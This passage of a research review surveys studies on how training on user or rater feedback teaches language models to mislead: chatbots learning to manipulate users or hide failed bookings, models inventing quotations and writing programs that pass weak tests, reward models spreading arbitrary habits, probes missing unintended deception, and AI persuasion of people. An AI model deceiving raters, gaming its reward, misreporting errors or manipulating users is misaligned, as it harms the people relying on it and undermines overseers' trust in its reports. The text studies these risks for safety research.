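Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the model's scores on the published tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

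The second was to have GPT-4o-mini screen conversations and discard the harmful ones before training. The versions tested included one with written principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions stated that the user couldn't see the call and that hiding an error was deceptive. The filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that bookings had succeeded. Instead, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, and the filter often let those conversations through.

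This result is worse than it may sound, because a user who decided to stay at home has no reason to complain, whereas a user who is falsely told that a booking succeeded will probably discover the lie when no ticket arrives.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's notes, and it often expressed a willingness to manipulate people for their own good. This suggests intent, though written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer. The researchers compare the chatbot's justifications to motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they already want to do.

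### When raters are right and training still goes wrong

Training can make a claim more common in a model's answers even if the claim fools no rater. Comparisons record which answer a rater preferred but not why, so training can also reward anything that regularly accompanies good answers. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed how a model could influence its own training this way.

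They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to link quality with an arbitrary habit. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model tended to give either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. They then ran ordinary RLHF on it:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts.
2. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a pair. In 41% of pairs, only the winner mentioned AI. In 0.1%, only the loser did.
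3. A reward model learned from the pairs. Shown two answers with similar content, it gave the one that mentioned AI a higher score 77% of the time.
4. Training against the reward model raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%.

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. In a survey of people that followed the same procedure, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one didn't in 36% of pairs, while the reverse was true in 1.3%.

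Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine more worrying habits, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and statements about self-preservation. They had the model write up to 16 answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. All nine habits became more common. The increase disappeared when answers with and without the habit were equally good, which confirms that the link between habit and quality caused it. In a separate test, a reward model learned the preference for "AI" when only 5% of its training pairs contained the link.

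In the town with lead in its water, suppose a model writes clearly when it tells residents the water is fine and confusingly when it tells them about the lead. Raters who don't know the test results and choose the clearer answer would teach the model to say the water is fine. This can produce the same false claim as belief shaping without changing what the raters believe, even if they follow their instructions perfectly.

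Collecting fresh comparisons, which had worked for Christiano and colleagues, took five rounds to suppress the model's habit of mentioning AI, and its answers improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the share of answers mentioning AI to 59% and 67%. But the resulting answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for a design that let the habit spread to every answer.

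Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and habit into the model, and they leave open whether it would arise in ordinary training. Someone who wanted to promote a brand or a political message could also create it. For the link to arise by accident, a model would have to be noticeably better at arguing for a false claim than for the true one. That seems plausible when most of its training text repeats the false claim, but none of these experiments tested it.

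### From simulated raters to people

Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that matter for the experiments above, most of which used ordinary chatbots as raters. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely showed realistic frustration, and gave more uniformly positive feedback than the people did. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a growing body of work that finds ordinary chatbots to be poor stand-ins for human users.

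*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared simulated ratings with the ratings people gave in 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. Models trained to simulate users matched the human ratings more closely than chatbots that were only told to act like users. But a simulator that predicts people's average satisfaction well can still be wrong about which falsehoods they would believe.

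Simulated raters may be easier or harder to mislead than real people. A cooperative simulated user may accept a claim that an irritated customer would check. But people get tired and rate in a hurry, and they may know less about a subject than a language model does. Most people would notice that 5, 8 and 28 don't add up to 31 if they did the sum, but a hurried rater may not do it.

El and Zou also tested some of their results on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. This shows that a style learned from simulated customers can appeal to real ones. It isn't evidence that the pitches deceived anyone, because nearly all of them were accurate and the researchers asked only which pitch would make people more likely to buy. Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they point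 to a study by Wen and colleagues that tested human raters.

The experiments provide even less evidence about whether a model would shape a rater's beliefs in advance so that the rater accepts a later claim. The advice setting in Williams and colleagues' study came closest to testing this. Conversations there had two turns, and training scored each conversation as a whole. If the chatbot's first reply persuaded a user to try something harmful, the user reported a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot more highly afterwards. The first reply therefore got credit for a later rating, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. But the researchers had written that good experience into the simulation, and the higher rating came only one message later.

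Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two turns, but training was unstable at that length, which they attribute to their method. The result is weak evidence that gradual manipulation is hard to learn, and it may not hold for better methods.

Longer conversations would still leave out the slowest kind of influence, which carries over from one conversation to the next. The simulated raters in these experiments kept no beliefs between conversations, so a model couldn't gain anything by misleading them in March about a question they would judge in May. Researchers could give simulated raters a lasting memory and let them read the model's earlier answers, but they would have to choose how readily those raters believe what they read and how often they discover the truth. In the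 example of the reassuring assistant, those two numbers determined whether manipulation increased the model's approval, and only experiments with people can measure them.

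## Experiments with human raters, and the dispute over them

To test whether people fall for the same tricks as simulated raters, researchers have to train a model and show people its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) and found that people approved far more of the model's wrong answers after training than before. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that faults in the training set-up had probably caused much of the effect.

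### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a collection of reading comprehension questions about passages that average nearly 4,000 words. Each question came with two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from a collection called APPS.

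Both tasks have gold labels, judgements of correctness made with fuller information than the raters had. For QuALITY, three to five people had worked out each right answer without a time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

Wen and colleagues used two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. After fine-tuning them on good examples, they trained them further with three different rewards:

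- For reading, a task-specific reward model predicted whether people would accept an answer and its argument. It learned from 8,525 judgements that people had made without a time limit.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

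The programming reward was a stand-in for human judgement. In a pilot study, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The reward correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

Human raters then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The 35 reading raters were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes, far too little time to read it all. The 10 programming raters were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run each program on tests they wrote themselves. Wen and colleagues had already dropped candidates who cheated, worked carelessly or agreed blindly with the model. They also paid raters more for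 correct judgements, an incentive to check for errors that a user pressing thumbs-up usually doesn't have.

### More approval without more right answers

The share of correct outputs barely changed after RLHF, but approval rose in all three set-ups.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
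| Share of judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-approval rate rose by up to 24.1 percentage points in reading and by 18.3 in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the raters were wrong more than half the time.

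With that reward, raters' errors rose much more than their approval did. An extra wrong approval raises both equally, while an extra wrong rejection raises errors and lowers approval. If correctness stayed the same, the share of outputs that were wrong but approved grew by about 11 percentage points, and the share that were right but rejected grew by about 5. In programming, nearly all the new errors were wrong approvals.

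Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters can't account for these results. The raters didn't make less effort either. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programming raters spent slightly longer on the outputs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is statistically the weakest, though, with only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

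Wen and colleagues also trained versions that earned reward only for correct outputs, and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval and the false-approval rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. The larger increases under the flawed rewards come close to what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

### How the wrong outputs won approval

Before RLHF, the reading-comprehension model often undermined its own wrong answers by citing irrelevant evidence, or by defending one answer at first and the other by the end. After RLHF, it argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. When asked about the effects of moving funds to open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with what looked like quotations from economic studies, giving precise sums for Britain, the United States and Australia. One rater agreed because the "statistics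 indicate that the answer is correct".

For some of its misleading evidence, the model quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so a rater who looked up the quotation would have found it. Other arguments consisted of plausible steps with a single error.

One-sided arguments can mislead people even when nobody has trained the model to make them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the share of AI answers people accepted that were wrong. That share was much higher with one kind of explanation than in the other conditions, and lowest when people saw the arguments for and against an answer together.

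In programming, wrong programs written after RLHF could pass all three to five tests that a rater devised, while those written before it typically failed the first one. In one case, the rater recognized that the earlier program was wrong but approved the later one, even though the earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the later one only 26.8%. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters struggled to read them and relied on tests instead. These programs also contained fewer of the common errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

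The model was rewarded for passing easy tests that stood in for human raters, and it unsurprisingly learned to pass them. Its programs also passed tests that raters invented later, so what it had learned worked on real people too. The raters' resulting false beliefs formed within minutes and concerned only the output on their screens. The model had no chance to influence what they believed beforehand.

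### Why the probes found nothing

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect the misleading programs. A probe is a detector that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Earlier researchers had built one from a single pair of examples in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, answering yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting one example's activations from the other's gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new output's activations lie along it.

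The probe scored 99.3% AUROC on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad output above a random good one, so guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues replaced the probe's simple direction with a small neural network and tried many settings, but on their own RLHF model even the best version did little better than guessing. They concluded that a detector tested only on deliberately trained deception may miss deception that arises unintentionally.

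This result doesn't show that the model hid what it knew. A sleeper agent has to register its trigger to react to it, which gives a probe something to find. But a model that has only learned to write programs that pass easy tests may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found that training models to persuade a simulated juror weakened their ability to notice their own falsehoods. If a model doesn't know that its output is wrong, a probe for dishonesty won't help, and developers need a way to detect the errors themselves.

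### What the model and its reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had intended to build on the study. They began by rerunning the reading experiment with the general reward, using the original code, and again the reward model's scores rose during training while accuracy slipped. But the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even before any RLHF, the starting model had chosen B 88.5% of the time.

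Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and found that it cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86–88% as insufficient. The model therefore had to guess most of the time. Its accuracy was about 52% before RLHF and 50% after, roughly what guessing between two answers would give.

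The reward models had even less information, because their input didn't include the story. They scored each argument from only the question and the two possible answers, so they could reward it for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The human raters in the final test, whose judgement the reward models were supposed to represent, did have the story.

A reader of the original paper would have had trouble noticing this. An appendix omits the story from its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the model's own inputs, even though the model received part of it.

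According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors said the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics replied that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that a company training a real product would treat both faults as major bugs.

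Wen and colleagues have a point about the reward models. Users often rate answers about documents they haven't read, and an experiment could reasonably imitate that. But this defence doesn't cover the shortened stories, since a rater's lack of time is no reason to withhold the text from the model. It also doesn't fit the paper's description of its method as a standard RLHF pipeline with no deliberate push towards deception. The researchers gave the model little chance to earn its reward honestly, although they didn't prompt it to deceive or show it examples of deception.

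### The corrected rerun

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the full story available to both the model and the general reward model. They needed a newer model that could handle long texts, and used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also told it to reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original model had answered first and produced its argument afterwards. The reward hacking disappeared, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training along with the reward model's scores.

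To separate the effects of these changes, they ran an ablation, which undoes some changes and keeps the rest. They shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement.

Yet the reward hacking didn't return in the ablation. Chandna and colleagues take this as a sign that the original result was fragile, but it is hard to reconcile with their own summary, in which they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. The newer model or the new prompts must have helped to remove it, and they didn't test which. The prompts may have helped because they described a checker that would mark each quotation as genuine or unverified. If the ablation kept that check, the reward model could still penalise invented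 quotations without seeing the story.

The critics counted reward hacking only when the reward model's score rose and accuracy fell. A model that kept guessing but learned to defend its guesses more persuasively wouldn't meet that definition, because its accuracy would stay near 50%. It would still match what Wen and colleagues measured in people, rising approval with almost no change in correctness.

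Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, which could have settled this. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes errors, and they might be more convincing than before. If the share of wrong answers that raters approved had risen from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original experiment, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would still have fallen, from about 24% to 20%, because there would have been fewer wrong answers.

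Chandna and colleagues also didn't retrain the programming model or test the task-specific reward model, though they expected the same problem with that reward model. They had a small academic budget, and each of their own training runs took eight expensive chips about three days. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

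### What survives

The measurements of human raters remain valid. Raters who could consult the story, and who earned more for being right, approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained. The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this, and it makes the size of the effect in the reading task a poor guide to what happens in real products. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already led to misleading behaviour in products trained on user feedback, but doubt that this study shows much about standard training on annotator feedback.

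The programming result holds up better because the model could read most of the problems in full. Its weakness is that the reward used only two of the available tests, whereas a developer with 34 tests for a problem would use them all. The experiment is therefore most relevant to work where no thorough check exists and a rater can try only a few simple cases.

The dispute suggests that a model learns to persuade when it can't learn to be right. The contrast between the original experiment and the corrected rerun supports this, although the ablation shows that missing information doesn't always produce reward hacking. The model that Wen and colleagues rewarded only for correct answers is a further complication, because it became more accurate on the reading task too. If it was trained on the same shortened stories, it could still learn to answer more accurately from them, and the text missing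 from the reward model's input did more damage than the text missing from the model's own.

### Models that knew the answer

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested people on a shopping assistant that did have the relevant facts and was later used in *Machine Bullshit*. One version was trained on simulated customers' immediate ratings, and another on ratings they gave after seeing a simulated outcome.

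The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Each participant had to ask the assistant about a required feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution. They rated the service, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the service again. True utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

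| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the first version would have done better to buy nothing, yet they initially rated it about as highly as the other group rated theirs. Having the facts didn't make the assistant honest, because its reward didn't depend on whether customers got what they needed. Wei and colleagues found the same with their simulated juror. Models that had the full list of evidence went from inventing about one claim per case to more than six when only the juror's change of belief earned a reward. The lesson from the reading experiment therefore extends to models that know the truth, which can also learn to mislead if the reward doesn't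 distinguish true claims from false ones.

Liang and colleagues didn't give participants an untrained version of the assistant, so the human test shows what difference the timing of the ratings made, but not whether RLHF made the assistant worse. In the simulated tests, true utility did fall during training.

### When rewarding the truth also makes errors harder to spot

Raters can become worse at catching errors even when training gives a model no incentive to mislead them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions less accurately and more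 slowly than solutions from before the training, especially on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably.

Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded a model for wrong solutions that a much smaller AI model accepted as right. Over successive rounds of training, people also found the errors harder to spot, which again suggests that errors that fool an AI judge can fool a person. In a third version, the model was rewarded only for a high score from the smaller model, as in ordinary RLHF, and people's accuracy didn't change significantly from one round to the next.

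Both results come from a ten-rater pilot that the researchers describe as flawed. The raters saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice could have hidden a real decline in the third version, and fatigue could have exaggerated the decline in the second.

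## Trials of how far AI systems can change what people believe

The human raters in those experiments had a few minutes to judge an output. Persuasion trials instead test whether a conversation with an AI system changes what people believe about the world, and whether the change lasts. In most trials, people rate a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a system that researchers have told to argue one side, and then rate the statement again. Training can reward this kind of manipulation only if such conversations can give people false beliefs.

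### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. On average, the chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference between these averages is small enough to be chance. However, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions.

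Suppose a rater's confidence that the town's water was fine rose by the same amount, from 55% to about 69%. The false answer's chance of winning a comparison would then rise from 55% to 68%, under the choice rule and values used earlier.

Participants also preferred the chatbot that promoted the theories. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, against 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theories, and said it gave them more new information. Costello and colleagues suggest that this may be because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so one chatbot affirmed their judgement and the other challenged it. Nobody trained a model on these ratings, but training on them would have favoured the false side.

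The new beliefs were easy to correct. After the conversation, researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. Raters who have picked up a false belief from an AI system seldom get a correction this quick and specific.

How well an AI system corrects false beliefs also depends on whether people trust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to talk people out of economic misconceptions without inventing evidence. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

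Costello and colleagues then told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. The remaining effect came partly from true statements arranged to mislead. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, belief rose by 5.1 points.

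The last experiment used four newer models with their developers' normal safeguards, and gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Average change in belief when told to promote a theory | Share of its claims rated false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so a developer can build a model that resists instructions to mislead people. This doesn't test whether a model would resist a reward for misleading them, because a model that learns from ratings to mislead people never receives an instruction it could refuse.

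People were more cautious about repeating what they had come to believe. When Claude or Grok promoted a theory, the share of participants who would post in its favour rose by about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the models argued against a theory, that share fell by 24 points. Costello and colleagues think people may worry that sharing doubtful claims will hurt their reputation. Ratings are usually private, so raters have less reason for such caution.

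### How long a changed belief lasts

Trials of political persuasion provide the best evidence on how long the effects last. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a ballot measure in Massachusetts. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. About a third of the persuasive effect across the experiments remained more than a month later. According to Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas raters usually have no reason to expect this.

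*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on British adults across 707 political issues. It found slightly more persistence, with 36–42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remaining after a month.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up. The researchers compared AI systems with skilled persuaders, including world-champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, but AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

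One conversation in March would therefore only slightly influence a rating the following January. If belief in the safety of the town's water faded as much as these opinions did, the false answer's chance of winning would drop from 68% to about 57%, slightly above the original 55%. Even a bias that small could affect a reward model if many raters shared it. The trials measured the effect of only one or a few conversations, but someone who uses an assistant every day might hear the same false claim again before the first effect wore off.

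### More claims, and less accurate ones

The AI's advantage over the debaters came mostly from the volume of its replies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

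Across the groups in the 2026 study, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so inaccurate claims seem to have helped persuade people too. Participants hardly noticed the inaccuracies. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with participants' sense that it had "lied or made things up". Asking raters whether an answer seems honest would be a poor way to find false claims.

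This doesn't mean falsehoods persuade better than truths. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information in 2025, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both that study and the voter experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

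Accuracy seems to fall because models run short of good evidence, or check it less carefully, when they try to say more. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to persuade with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training that rewarded persuasion could produce more false claims in the same way, even if it never favoured a false claim over a true one. Telling a model to be truthful doesn't fully prevent this. Two commentators quoted by Nature Asia point out that chatbots in the voter experiments spread inaccuracies unevenly despite such instructions, because of gaps in what the models "know".

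### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

People who can't spot an individual false claim might still learn to distrust a system that keeps making them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions that have a definite answer. Their study is therefore closer to the rating of factual answers than the political trials are.

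Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and gave their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

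The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Confidence in own answer beforehand | Feedback | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | 95% | No | 38% | 48% |

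Participants who received feedback relied much less on the assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference, even when the assistant argued against a correct answer that people felt sure of (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). The third experiment also included 217 students who saw only a one-line hint stating an answer. They switched answers in 17% of cases, compared with 42% after a conversation.

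Feedback didn't remove the assistant's influence on people who were unsure. In the first experiment, 61% followed an assistant they had just seen get four answers wrong, though the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Participants also couldn't tell why it had been wrong. On a seven-point scale, they rated "it made mistakes" (5.7) almost the same as "someone told it to mislead us" (5.9).

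Some participants without feedback did resist false claims. In the early conversations of the third experiment, which covered questions they felt confident about, the assistant persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had heard four false arguments trusted the assistant just as much in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

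Confidence mattered in the combined results too. Among people who were 50% confident in their answer, the assistant was only about 1 percentage point more successful when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points. Participants who rated themselves as knowing more about a subject were no harder to persuade, though only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced". This is some reason to doubt that hiring raters with a general background in a subject would be enough to prevent manipulation.

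A good record also made the assistant more persuasive when it was wrong. In the first experiment, after being right four times, the assistant persuaded 96% of the participants it steered towards a false answer. There were only 24 of them, but a similar pattern appeared in a fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave feedback to online workers. They switched answers 90% of the time after four correct answers from the assistant, and 55% after two correct and two wrong ones. Human advisers gained little from a good record. An AI system that told the truth wherever people could check would earn trust that it could then use to mislead them on questions they couldn't check.

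The students had no financial reason to be accurate, and all five conversations took place in one session. Annotators have more at stake, but they seldom find out whether an answer was right, so they are more like the groups without feedback.

### Confidence from selected evidence

A system can also make people more confident in a false belief without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly and has no wish to be proved right.

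Their reasoner is looking for a hidden rule and updates by Bayes' theorem. After seeing n examples,

belief in a rule ∝ starting belief × P(example 1 | rule) × … × P(example n | rule)

where each P is the probability of seeing that example if the rule were true. If the examples are a fair sample from the true rule, belief converges on it. But suppose the reasoner tells a chatbot their best guess, and the chatbot picks examples that fit the guess. A reasoner who takes those examples for a fair sample becomes more and more confident in the guess, whether or not it is right.

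Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose the true rule allows 40 sets of three numbers, and a narrower, false rule allows only 10 of them. A person who gives the narrow rule a 60% chance mentions it to the chatbot, which replies with a set that fits it. That set has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 40 chance under the true one, so the odds on the narrow rule quadruple. The person's confidence rises to 86%, then to 96% after a second such set. If the chatbot instead picked sets at random from the 40 that the true rule allows, three out of four would disprove the narrow rule.

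Batista and Griffiths also prove that these conversations don't move a population of such reasoners towards the truth. In the example, suppose 60% of people guess the narrow rule and 40% the true one, and the chatbot gives each person an example drawn from their own guess. Most people's beliefs change, but the average belief in the narrow rule stays at exactly 60%. Someone who knew how the chatbot chose its examples would learn nothing from them, so they wouldn't become more confident.

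The experiment tested the idea on 557 people recruited online. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated their confidence. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them two more sets of numbers, and they guessed again after each. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
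|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With no special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People given random examples found the rule most often, although 70% of them still missed it. Those who missed it became much less confident, so they had at least stopped believing a wrong answer. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance, but the evidence for the effect on confidence is much stronger.

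Batista and Griffiths list training on human approval as one possible reason the chatbot gave examples that matched users' guesses, but this experiment doesn't establish that. The model may also have treated a guess as a request for matching examples. Batista and Griffiths cite earlier work in which users rated sycophantic answers as better, so training on approval could at least reinforce this behavior.

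A rater who asked an assistant to help confirm that the town's water was safe could be misled in the same way if the assistant reported only the nine clean tests.

### Persuading people without understanding them

In Cotra's argument about highly capable systems, a model works out what its raters know and want. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to test whether persuasion requires that ability.

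In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the effects of each proposal, while the target knows only some. Revealing two particular facts wins the target over, but revealing everything makes the target choose a different proposal. In half the games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other half the persuader had to ask or infer it. The target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, a person acting out assigned values, or a person with their own values.

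| Target | Could the persuader see what the target knew and valued? | o3's success | Human persuaders' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes | 65% | 22% |
| Program | No | 6% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | Yes | 66% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | No | 51% | 34% |
| Person with their own values | Yes | 94% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | No | 43% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the target knew and wanted. It still persuaded about half the people in the equivalent games with assigned values, though it asked them almost no questions. Instead, it revealed an average of 4.4 facts per game, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders.

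People were easier to persuade than the program, partly because they volunteered what they knew and wanted. They were also willing to pick a proposal that suited both sides. Those with assigned values almost never chose worse than the program would have, so o3's success with them doesn't mean it deceived them. The results for people with their own values are less certain, because they come from only 18 and 23 games for o3. o3 also dates from April 2025, and newer models may plan better.

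Even so, o3 changed people's choices without detailed knowledge of them. Training could reward a persuasive style that works on most people, as in the selection process described earlier. A monitor that searched the model's written reasoning for plans about its raters might then find none.

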